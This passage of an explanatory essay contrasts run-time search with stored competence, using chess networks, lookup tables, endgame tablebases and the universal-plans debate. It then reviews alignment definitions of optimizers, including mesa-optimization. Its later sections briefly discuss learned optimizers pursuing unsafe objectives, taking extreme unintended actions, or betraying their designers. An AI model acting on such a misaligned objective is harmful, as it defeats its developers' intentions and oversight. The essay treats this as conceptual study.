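Later networks play better with much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed a transformer around the geometry of the board to help it relate squares such as those on the same diagonal. With a single forward pass, it reached a rating of 2347, on a scale where DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network is fixed at 2299. It used about a thirtieth as much computation per move as DeepMind's network.

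*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design again. Its 191-million-parameter network learned from games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move. It reached a rating of 2374 using its policy alone and 2466 when it compared the values of the positions after each legal move. The policy needed 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's largest network.

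Their tournament included no programs that search, so it can't measure the remaining gap directly. But it used the same 2299 reference point, and DeepMind's two smaller networks received ratings close to their earlier ones. If the scales also match at higher ratings, the new network's 2466 would put it level with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search, 245 points below the Stockfish teacher, and 392 below the older Leela with search.

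That is only a rough estimate, because ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated networks only by their games against Stockfish, and put DeepMind's 136-million-parameter network at 2584 and the 270-million one at 2505. In the original ratings, the larger network was ahead.

Searching programs have also improved, partly because they use the same new networks. Monroe and colleagues compared their network with an older Leela network of similar size. The new one was 278 points stronger when both played from the policy alone, but only 105 to 112 points stronger when both used Leela's full search. Although these figures come from different tournaments, they suggest that a better network narrows the gap between playing with and without search, since the search was already correcting some of the weaker network's mistakes. Even a shallow search can make a weaker program much stronger.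 *CHSM8* reports that looking three moves deep raised the rating of another network, ChessLFM, from 1687 to 2001, but took about 30 times as long per move.

Part of the gap might come from training the network to copy a search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the move a search examines most isn't always the best one for a player who can't search. The training positions also come from games by a stronger player, so they differ from the positions the network reaches by itself. To correct for both, they took the network that had scored 2374 and trained it further through self-play without search. The best version gained only 16.6 rating points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and they caution that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates the gain. When they instead trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating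 fell by 258 points.

The original network makes more errors in positions that require longer calculation. It solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 98.8% of mate-in-two, 92.6% of mate-in-three, 77.2% of mate-in-four and 58.0% of mate-in-five. Longer solutions give more chances for error, but that explains little of the decline. If the network made mistakes at the same rate per move as in the mate-in-two puzzles, it would solve about 97% of the mate-in-five puzzles.

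When the network chose a wrong move on a larger set of puzzles, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. A search limited to the network's top two moves would therefore include the correct move in most of the positions where the network fails.

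## What happens when the mapping is a giant lookup table?

A *giant lookup table* stores one output for every possible input, so the system only has to find the right entry and read it. It doesn't need to generalize, unlike the chess networks, which mostly faced positions that had not appeared in training.

A lookup table is the extreme case of amortized optimization. Suppose an engineer runs Controller A to convergence at every position from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.01 and records each push. The resulting table has 801 entries, and the amortization gap is zero at each of those positions because the stored push is the one A would have computed.

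The table's entries are also independent of each other, unlike the pushes of the straight-line policy, which all depended on k. Changing the entry for x = 1 leaves the other 800 unchanged. Filling in a table is therefore direct optimization, done once for each case, with the answers saved.

This also means the table has no entry for x = 1.005. The program could use the nearest entry, but that assumes nearby positions need similar pushes, so the system would no longer be a pure table. Explicit model predictive control moves much further from a pure table, since each of its entries is a formula that covers a whole region of states.

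### States and histories

The cart's table needs only the present position, because the cart's past doesn't otherwise affect the best push. If the cart could roll, the best push would also depend on its speed. A controller that measured only positions would have to calculate the speed from the last two, so its table would need an entry for each pair of positions, or 801² = 641,601 entries.

A table over present states is enough if the state includes everything about the past that still matters. Otherwise the table needs an entry for every possible history of inputs. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls a system of this kind a *table-driven agent*. It adds each new observation to a list of everything it has observed so far, then looks up the whole list. If there are P possible observations at each step and the agent runs for T steps, the table needs

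P + P² + … + P^T

entries. Consider a self-driving taxi with one camera that records 640 by 480 pixels in 24-bit colour, 30 times a second. An hour of driving produces about 800 billion bits of video, so the number of possible recordings is about 10 to the power of 240 billion.

The input to a language model is also a history, consisting of the text so far divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and contexts of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000 possible contexts, or about 10^4699. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up as much memory as a table with a trillion one-token entries. Such a table could cover all 2.5 billion two-token contexts, but not all 125 trillion three-token contexts.

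Most of these contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, and a practical table could leave them out. But a table limited to text people have already written would have no entry for most new paragraphs.

Finding an entry in a giant table could still be quick in principle. If the table is stored as a tree and each token selects a branch, the program reaches the right entry for a 1,000-token context in 1,000 steps. Such a table requires very little computation at run time, but an enormous amount of storage and of computation beforehand.

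### Chess endgame tablebases

Complete tables exist for chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain. An *endgame tablebase* stores the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces.

Programs build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which works backwards from checkmate. The program lists every legal position with the chosen pieces, once for each side to move. It marks checkmates as lost for the player to move and stalemates as drawn. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Each pass through the list finds wins and losses further from checkmate. When a pass finds nothing new, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so builders complete the smaller tables first and look up those results.

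The largest complete set covers every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. According to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free version, which uses de Man's Syzygy format. In the forum thread *7-men Syzygy attempt*, de Man gives the number of legal positions as about 26 billion with five pieces, 3.8 trillion with six and 424 trillion with seven. Adding the sixth and seventh pieces each multiplied the number by more than 100.

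The full set takes about 17 tebibytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Without compression, recording a win, draw or loss would take at least 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). The results compress well because they have a lot of structure. For example, if one side has a queen and the other has only a king, nearly every position is a win for the side with the queen. A program can store a long run of identical results as one short code.

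With a hundred times as many positions and the same compression, a complete eight-piece set would take about 1,700 tebibytes. Builders have so far covered only part of it. Lichess describes a partial set called "op1", for positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither can promote unless a capture clears the way. There are only 120 ways to place such a pair, compared with 2,256 for one white and one black pawn without this restriction. The set also leaves out very unbalanced endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn. Even so, slightly more than half of the eight-piece endings reached on Lichess in 2025 were of the op1 type.

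A program that plays from a tablebase still makes a small comparison at run time. The main Syzygy tables store results, not moves, so the program looks up the position after each legal move and chooses one that keeps the win. The state-value policy in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment follows the same procedure, but uses a network's estimates instead of exact values. With exact results alone, the program would also have the networks' difficulty finishing won games. Syzygy therefore has a second set of tables for the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which lets the program make progress.

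A chess engine can also combine the tables with search. When a line of play gets down to seven pieces, the engine can look up the exact result and stop searching that line.

### Ruling out a table by its size

A finite number of tests alone can't rule out that a program is a lookup table, because a table could contain an entry for each test. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood shows that tests can rule it out if the program's length is also known. A table needs an entry for every input it answers correctly, so it must grow to pass more tests, while a program that computes the function stays the same length.

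Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input and its output, and searches this list for the input it receives. Storing a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs of a billion bits each in full would take 200 billion bits. But the table can store short codewords instead, and a separate part of the program can translate between the codewords and the full strings. The bound comes from how short the codewords can be.

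A table with N inputs and N outputs has 2N cells. Let nᵢ be the number of cells that contain string i, and ℓᵢ the length of its codeword in bits. The length of the table is then

L = Σ nᵢℓᵢ.

The program has to be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Without separators between them, this is possible only if the lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1.

The inequality works like a budget. A codeword of one bit uses half of it, a codeword of two bits uses a quarter, and so on. Minimizing L within this budget gives ℓᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ), so strings that appear more often get shorter codewords. If all the inputs and outputs are different, every nᵢ is 1 and the table needs at least

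2N log₂(2N) bits.

In Harwood's example, a black box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. Suppose its program is 10,000 bits long and no test input already ends in a thousand zeros, so all the strings are different. A table of 501 pairs needs at least 9,989 bits and might fit. A table of 502 pairs needs at least 10,011 bits, so a box that gives the right answer for 502 inputs can't be a pure table. It may still be computing some other function that gives the same outputs for those inputs.

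A table takes fewer bits to encode when its outputs repeat. If the function instead returned "yes" for half the inputs and "no" for the other half, each output would need only a two-bit codeword, and ruling out a table would take about 792 inputs. Harwood therefore recommends testing inputs that should give many different outputs.

The bound also depends on the table storing its inputs. Syzygy doesn't store them, because it uses the position to calculate where in the table to look. Under Harwood's formula, each of the 424 trillion seven-piece positions would take about 50 bits to store, far more than the 0.35 bits Syzygy uses. A commenter on the essay noted that a program could also apply some function to the input before looking it up, and suggested that the number of different outputs gives a more reliable bound. Harwood agreed that this is the relevant number for ruling out tables anywhere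 in a program. It gives a much weaker test, though. A chess ending has only three possible results, so this test would not rule out a large tablebase as a table, while the original bound would.

Commenters also objected that real programs mix tables with computation. For example, a program could square a whole number's last digit by computing the digit and then looking up its square in a table with ten entries. Harwood replied that such a program isn't a table as a whole. In a pure table each input has its own row, whereas here infinitely many inputs share each row. The program is short because it uses the fact that the function depends only on the last digit, so the bound classifies it correctly.

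Another commenter proposed a program that can check whether y is the right answer for x, but can find y only by trying every possible y until one passes. This program searches at run time and can be very short. Harwood's bound would distinguish it from a table, but not from a program that calculates y with a formula. Similarly, a short program that controls the cart correctly at enough positions can't be a table of pushes, but it could be either Controller A or Controller B.

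### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether a robot could store a reaction to every situation. A classical planner takes a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. An unexpected event can make that sequence useless while the robot is carrying it out. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that takes only the goal and produces, in advance, a *universal plan* specifying what to do in each situation that might arise. In one example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them down. The robot doesn't need to plan again after each disturbance, because the universal plan already covers the new situation.

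Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued two years later that such plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, and asked how big an electronic circuit would have to be to represent one. With n sensors that are each on or off, there are 2^n situations. If the robot has a actuators that it can switch on or off, there are

(2^a)^(2^n)

possible universal plans. A circuit with g two-input gates can take at most

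16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

forms. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a actuators can receive its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

Most plans have a circuit only if g grows roughly as fast as 2^n. With a single actuator, the formulas give about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and 15 billion for 40. Allowing small errors in the robot's actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't avoid the problem, because even a circuit that only controls whether the robot acts needs this many gates.

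Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. He acknowledged that Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for the task, but objected that Nilsson had given it special sensors, including one that reports how much of the word is already in place. Sensors like these do most of the work of choosing an action before the plan receives its input.

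In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman replied that the counting argument proves too much. It applies to any function of many inputs, so it would equally show that vision is impossible because an image has many pixels. Most functions do need enormous circuits, but the functions that matter in practice have structure that lets much smaller circuits compute them. Ginsberg had recognized part of this difficulty. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he conceded that planning could work only because the environment is predictable.

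Chapman supported his reply with a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of labelled blocks. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways. Its central circuit has 152 gates and directs a visual system that keeps a few markers on places of interest in the image. One marker starts at the bottom of the stack to be copied. The visual system finds another block with the same label and places a second marker on it. Blockhead moves any blocks on top of it to the table, one at a time, and then adds the marked block to the new stack. It then moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until it reaches the top.

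This procedure works for every arrangement because it doesn't depend on most of the differences between arrangements. When Blockhead clears the blocks above the one it needs, it doesn't matter which blocks they are. A table would need a separate entry for each possibility.

Blockhead is less direct evidence against Ginsberg than it first appears. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as a function from present sensor readings to actions, and Blockhead isn't one because its markers are a form of memory. The 152 gates also don't include the visual system, which finds blocks by their labels. In Chapman's implementation, this system had direct access to the simulated blocks instead of processing an image. But Chapman argued that most of the visual operations are general-purpose and that human vision has similar ones, so Ginsberg's objection to Nilsson's sensors applies less to them.

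*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a way to respond faster by using more storage. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) calculated how much storage they need. The size of an average plan grows in proportion to w/log w, where w is the number of possible situations. A world of N blocks has about N^N situations, but Schoppers's universal plans for it grow only as N³. Going from 9 blocks to 18 therefore makes the plan about eight times as large, while the number of situations rises from 387 million to about 4 × 10^22.

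The saving comes from variables. A rule such as "if block A must be clear and block B is on top of it, move B to the table" applies to any pair of blocks, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each pair. Schoppers also derived a general estimate for plans with variables. Suppose that each action requires p conditions, that v of these introduce a new variable, and that each variable could stand for any of b objects. The plan then grows in proportion to

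(w/log w)^k, with k = 1/log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 9, the exponent k is about 0.46. For 387 million situations, this reduces the estimate from about 14 million to about 1,900, ignoring constant factors. If no condition introduces a new variable, the exponent is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

### What the dispute settled

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg noted that they seemed to agree on a distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some. In his original article, he did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely situations. He thought stored reactions were suitable for walking or playing a video game, but that a robot also needed to be able to think further when it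 met something unexpected. Neither side showed which real tasks have enough structure for a small universal plan.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström judged that the exchange did "not settle the question" formally, and proved results about when small universal plans exist. They required a plan to reach the goal from every state where that is possible, and showed that this is easy to achieve if the plan can be either very large or very slow. The large plan is amortized optimization in its purest form, since it stores an action for every state. With m true-or-false facts there are 2^m states, but a tree that checks one fact at a time finds the right action in m steps. The slow plan is direct optimization in its purest form, since it consists only of a planner. At every step, it finds a shortest route to the goal from the present state, takes the first action and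 discards the rest.

The planner has to find a *shortest* route, because otherwise the robot may never reach the goal. Suppose the goal is to turn on a lamp, and there is also an irrelevant fan. When the fan is on, the planner's route is to turn it off and then turn on the lamp. When the fan is off, the route is to turn on the fan and then the lamp. Both routes are valid, but a robot that takes only the first action and then replans will switch the fan on and off forever.

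Some planning problems probably have no universal plan that is both small and fast. Jonsson and Bäckström translated a standard hard problem, deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to make it true, into a planning problem. All formulas with n variables use the same actions and goal and differ only in the starting state, so a single universal plan for that goal would have to handle all of them. If the plan's size and running time grew only as a fixed power of n, it could solve the hard problem far more efficiently than most computer scientists believe is possible. (Technically, the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems, would collapse.) Techniques such as Schoppers's variables can't overcome this limit, although they may produce small plans for particular kinds of problems.

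Blocks are one such kind, but only if the robot may take extra moves. Jonsson and Bäckström cite Bart Selman's 1994 result, which rests on a similar assumption, that small universal plans can't always find the shortest sequence of moves even in the blocks world. This is compatible with Blockhead's success, since Chapman claimed that it acts correctly from every arrangement, not that it uses the fewest moves.

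A universal plan small enough to store usually isn't stored as a table. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson note in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that designers often write such a plan as an algorithm, and that any compact representation depends on structure in what it represents. The impossibility result applies only to plans that always reach the goal whenever it is reachable. It doesn't rule out a small, fast mapping that usually succeeds, such as a chess network that plays well without search but sometimes fails to win from a winning position.

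## Do definitions of an optimizer require run-time search?

Controllers A and B are small versions of Jonsson and Bäckström's two extreme plans, one that plans afresh at every step and one that stores an action for every state. Whether the stored plan and Controller B are optimizers, or only products of optimization, depends on the definition. The alignment literature draws on at least five definitions, and only one of them requires a search at run time. Three others classify A and B the same way, and the fifth divides optimization into two kinds, of which B does only one.

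### Searching with an explicit objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set two conditions for an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It must search internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or something similar, and it must look for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Controller A meets both conditions, because it tries one push after another and uses the cost function to improve them. Controller B meets neither, because it calculates a single push and contains no cost function.

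The definition therefore classifies the two controllers differently even though they push the cart identically. Hubinger and colleagues intend this. They treat being an optimizer as a fact about the algorithm a system runs, and they distinguish what a system was *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes* for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for an object that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't optimize. On this view B is like the cap, because an engineer optimized it to bring the cart to the mark efficiently but B itself doesn't optimize for anything.

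The definition's main use is for trained models. Training is the *base optimizer*, which searches through possible parameter settings for one that does well on the *base objective*, such as a loss function. If the resulting model also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the function its search optimizes is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever function happened to work well in training. By this definition, a model that learns a separate answer for every input is not a mesa-optimizer, however good its answers are.

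### Hitting an unlikely target

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an older measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* that depends only on results. As Flint (2020) summarizes it in *The ground of optimization*, a process optimizes when part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. The smaller the target relative to the space of possibilities, the greater the optimization power.

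The usual unit is the bit, which corresponds to halving the space once. Suppose the cart is at x = 1 and the motor accepts pushes from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Only one of the 201 possible pushes, −0.5, has the lowest cost, so a controller that chooses it scores log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. If A stopped after four adjustments, it would push about −0.44. Thirteen of the 201 pushes do at least that well, so A's score would fall to log₂(201/13), or about 4 bits. B scores 7.7 bits every time. The score doesn't depend on how a controller finds its push, so B is as powerful an optimizer as A, and more powerful than A when A stops early.

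Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* argues against definitions of this type, which compare the outcome with what would happen if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle keeps its water much more reliably with a lid than without one, so the lid would count as an optimizer. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski but did not find it decisive, because Yudkowsky's version can exclude the lid on the grounds that a lid is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. A liver is much harder to describe than a lid. Filan would earn no money without a working liver, and it is hard to imagine a change to the liver that would make him much richer, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance.

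The comparison can also wrongly exclude an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines thinking hard about a game of Go while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so by this test he isn't optimizing to win. A commenter replied that the answer depends on Filan's goal. If he wants his side to win by any means, not letting Shin play is a shortcoming, but if he wants to win unaided, he is pursuing that goal well. The commenter added that this reply works only if goals must be simple, since otherwise any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving that way.

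Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Ideally, someone could apply it by reading a program's source code, because one purpose of a definition is to avoid running programs that contain unwanted optimizers. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he knew of no such definition. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers in the theory of agents, reports that no formal definition is generally accepted.

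### Returning to the target after a disturbance

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, towards a smaller *target set*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on, which here are the controller and the cart.

Both controllers pass this test because the cart approaches the mark from any position. If someone shoves it from 1 to 5, it moves to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then halves its distance at every step. Flint's definition therefore doesn't require search.

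A contains an optimizing system of its own, while B is only part of a larger one. Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If you overwrite its current estimate while it is running, it still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. A's search has the same property. At x = 1, each adjustment removes 40% of the distance between A's guess and −0.5. If you overwrite the guess with 0.8, the next three guesses are 0.28, −0.03 and −0.22, and A still converges to −0.5. If you overwrite B's push, the cart receives the wrong push, and B can correct the error only after it reads the new position.

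Flint also asks how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target, a property he calls *retargetability*. Tripling the penalty on effort requires changing one number in A, but deriving a new rule for B (push −x/4 when x is between −4 and 4, and push with full force otherwise). It would also change 798 of the 801 pushes stored in the table.

The bottle cap fails the test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target set, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint rejects the question about the liver. A person trying to earn money and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, but no single part of it has to be the optimizer. He compares looking for one to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

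This definition includes some very simple things. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers makes the system stronger, because it can recover from more kinds of disturbance. One commenter pointed out that a metal bar qualifies too, since its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. *Defining optimization* accepts such cases and treats agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer.

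Another commenter noted that the strength of an optimizing system depends on how someone describes it. You could add irrelevant variables to a program and have it always reset them to zero. This would make the basin as large as you liked without changing the size of the target set, so the program would look like a very powerful optimizer.

### One attempt or many

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to Hubinger and colleagues that people use "optimization" for two things. In *selection*, a process can try any candidate, find out how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system gets a single path through the world, and each action affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly every route and then keep the best one.

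A and B are both controllers, since every push moves the real cart. A also selects, because it can consider any number of pushes before making one. Demski observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program. But he doesn't want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection. That would exclude plants, which have no apparent representation of a target but achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

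Yudkowsky's measure is easier to apply to selection than to control. A selection process has a definite list of candidates and a way to score them. For a controller, whoever applies the measure has to choose which alternative outcomes to compare against. The 201 pushes in the example were one choice, and another would be a cart with no controller, which stays where it is. The controller may not contain a utility function either, so whoever applies the measure has to supply that too.

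Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise and found exceptions to each. Selection usually comes with good feedback on every candidate, but stochastic gradient descent is a selection process with noisy feedback, and one can imagine a thermostat, which is a controller, with perfect information. In control, earlier choices usually affect later options, but they don't in a bandit problem, where someone chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts that don't change. It is still a control problem because every pull wins or loses something. Selection usually happens before anything depends on the outcome, but natural selection acts on living organisms.

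Search also involves a kind of control. Each evaluation takes computation, so a good search has to choose its next candidate carefully. A does this by following the slope of the cost function instead of trying pushes at random. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. On that reading, the same chess program is a controller when we ask how well it plays a real opponent and a selector when we ask how it searches the game tree.

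### Predicting behaviour from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. If the predictions are good, the description is justified. For Dennett it doesn't matter whether a tree works out how to catch sunlight or evolution did so in advance. A thermostat also has a goal in this sense, though a very abstract one, since the same device could regulate the water level if you connected it to a bathtub, or the speed if you connected it to a car.

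We can predict every push by either controller from the goal of getting near the mark without much effort, so B qualifies as fully as A does.

Filan objects to a related definition, under which an optimizer is a system that you can predict from an objective but can't usefully predict from its mechanism. He points out that this definition fails once you have the source code. Someone who knows B's rule can predict a push by halving x, which is easier than working out what a cost-minimizing agent would do. B would then count as an optimizer only for people who haven't read its code. A would also stop counting as one for anyone who has solved the cart problem, since they can predict A's pushes with B's formula.

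### Why someone might require search

More than one goal may fit the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. More formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, such as a function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. A commenter complained that "perfect" leaves several choices unspecified, including how to decide between functions that explain the behaviour equally well.

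The cart shows how much that choice can matter. A and B minimize (x + u)² + u² one step at a time. A controller that minimizes the total of (x + u)² + 2u² over all future steps makes the same pushes from every position. It penalizes effort twice as heavily, but it also takes into account that moving closer to the mark now reduces the effort needed later, and these two differences cancel exactly.

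Suppose each controller then receives the information that the cart is at x = 1 and will be removed after the next push. The far-sighted controller no longer has later steps to prepare for, so its push shrinks from −0.5 to −0.33, while A still pushes −0.5. Someone could predict this difference from the functions the two controllers minimize, but not from their past behaviour alone. B also pushes −0.5, but only because its rule cannot take the new information as input. That rule fits both objectives equally well, and nothing inside B favours either one.

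Hubinger defended his definition with this example on AXRP, Filan's podcast. Suppose a model learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. If it can still navigate, it might go to the exit or to the arrow. Its behaviour in training can't show which, because both goals led to the same place. A model with no internal objective could also behave the same way in training by using a collection of heuristics, and it might generalize in yet another way.

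Hubinger also argued that training favours some algorithms over others even when they behave identically, for example because some are simpler. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, researchers therefore need to know how an optimizer works internally.

The search condition also identifies models that pose a particular danger. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model with a powerful search may take extreme actions, far outside what its programmers intended, because those actions score highest on its objective.

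### Why someone might not

Much of this case is for looking inside a system, not for requiring it to search. You also need to know B's mechanism, which is a rule, to predict how B will behave in new conditions.

Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the internal objective deserves its special status. He gave the example of a network that learns to play a video game by Q-learning. It acts as if it wants a high score, and this description keeps predicting its behaviour in new situations as long as its learned Q-values are accurate there. A system that searches, by contrast, may rely on a learned model of the world that is wrong in new situations, and its internal objective would then predict its behaviour poorly.

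Controller A can fail in this way. Suppose the motor becomes five times as strong, so that x becomes x + 5u, and nobody updates the cost function. From x = 1, both controllers push −0.5 and send the cart to −1.5. The cart then moves to 2.25, then to −2.75, and alternates between those two positions forever. A's search doesn't prevent this, because A evaluates its pushes with the wrong model of the motor. We therefore can't predict that A will approach the mark just because that is its objective.

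A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied to Everitt, though unsure of the rebuttal. The reply argued that if you know a system uses an internal evaluation, you can expect it to fail where that evaluation no longer matches the world, whereas if you know only that it seems to pursue something, you can't tell when it will stop. This is a fair answer in A's case, since anyone who knew its cost function and the motor's new strength could have predicted the swings. But someone who knew B's rule could have predicted them equally well. The reply therefore supports studying mechanisms in general more than it supports a special category for systems that search.

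Another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, argued that it isn't clear what internal search would mean in a network that training has adjusted little by little. A's program has a loop and a variable that holds the current guess, but a network has layers of arithmetic, with nothing to mark one number as a candidate and another as its score. Another critic doubted the assumption that a trained network is, at its core, something like a program, and doubted that human thinking is either. Another commenter gave the example of someone who writes a poem one line at a time, guided by intuition. The writer produces a very specific poem but doesn't seem to have searched through the space of poems.

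Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this and the difficulty of interpreting networks make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. In a footnote, they explain that their ultimate concern is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

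Systems with stored competence are a reason to doubt that an optimizer must search at run time. Chapman's Blockhead copies a stack of blocks from any arrangement, and recovers if someone knocks the blocks over, without considering alternative plans. Demski thinks a system like this, with no internal search, could be powerful and severely misaligned. He expects that, unlike a system that searches, it would not betray its designers through a plan it had explicitly reasoned out.

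### Three cases on the boundary

Some programs optimize at run time without searching. Suppose a program receives a cost function, differentiates it symbolically, sets the derivative to zero and solves for the answer. It never generates a second candidate, yet if you give it a new cost function, it immediately returns the new best push, just as A would. It is a direct optimizer, but it doesn't search in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Guided missiles may be a real example. Demski suspects that they plan with explicit formulas, in which case they would lack a "goal" under that definition, even though they represent an objective and calculate how to achieve it.

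This program is also hard to fit to Flint's definition. A commenter under his essay objected that the program has no sequence of improving guesses, so it has no starting guess and nothing to disturb. Someone else suggested treating the computer's initial state as the starting point. The objector answered that the possible initial states and the target states might not overlap, whereas Flint's definition requires the basin to contain the target set. This problem doesn't arise when the program steers a cart, because the program and cart together return to the mark.

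The opposite case is a search with no explicit objective. One commenter gave the example of a single line of code that repeatedly replaces y with

y(1.5 − xy²/2).

With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, then 0.498, and approaches 0.5, which is 1/√4. The line comes from Newton's method, and each repetition improves the answer, but the quantity it reduces doesn't appear in the code.

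Controller A can lose its objective in the same way. The slope of its cost function is 2(x + u) + 2u, so an adjustment with a step size of 0.1 replaces u with 0.6u − 0.2x. A programmer could store that formula and delete the cost function. Between −2 and 2, where the motor's limits don't matter, A would try the same values of u in the same order and reach the same push. But it would no longer represent its objective explicitly, and changing the penalty on effort would again mean redoing the algebra. The commenter proposed relaxing the condition to require only that someone could work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, which is true of the shortened A.

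Ruoss and colleagues' action-value chess policy is a harder case. Given a position, it scores the roughly 30 legal moves and plays the highest-scoring one, so it meets both of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions if they are read literally. Everitt's example of Q-learning raised the same problem. The author who replied to him suggested that a Q-learning network might count as a rudimentary optimizer because it compares actions by their estimated reward. Everitt agreed that a policy trained directly on reward might have been a better example.

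But if comparing scores is enough, many networks are optimizers. The behavioural cloning policy also plays the move with the highest score. An image classifier outputs the label with the highest score, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers. One way to narrow the definition is to require that the scores estimate success. The action-value network would still qualify because its score estimates how well a move will turn out, but the cloning network would not, because its score estimates how likely Stockfish would be to choose the move.

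On that basis, the action-value policy searches, but only one move deep. Once it has scored every legal move, extra computation can't improve its choice. Like AlphaGo Zero's search, it optimizes directly against learned estimates.

A thermostat is simpler, and much like Controller B. It compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It stores its target explicitly but never considers an alternative action, so a definition that requires search excludes it. Demski notes that the target need not be stored in one place. In a device with many sensors and many ways to act, the target could be implicit in how these are connected. He describes plants as very complex thermostats. A thermostat still makes an unlikely outcome reliable. If the temperature of an unheated room were equally likely to be in any of 32 one-degree bands, keeping it in one particular band would take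 5 bits of optimization.

The table gives the verdicts for the two controllers and the other cases.

| System | Searches with an explicit objective? | Returns to a target when disturbed? | Selection or control? | Makes an unlikely result happen? | Do goals predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | Yes | Yes, with the cart | Control, with selection inside | Yes | Yes |
| Controller B | No | Yes, with the cart | Control | Yes, as much as A | Yes |
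| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither | Yes, unless a simpler description rules it out | Only trivially |
| Program that solves for the minimum | Has the objective but doesn't search | Disputed for the program alone | Control, if it steers something | Yes | Yes |
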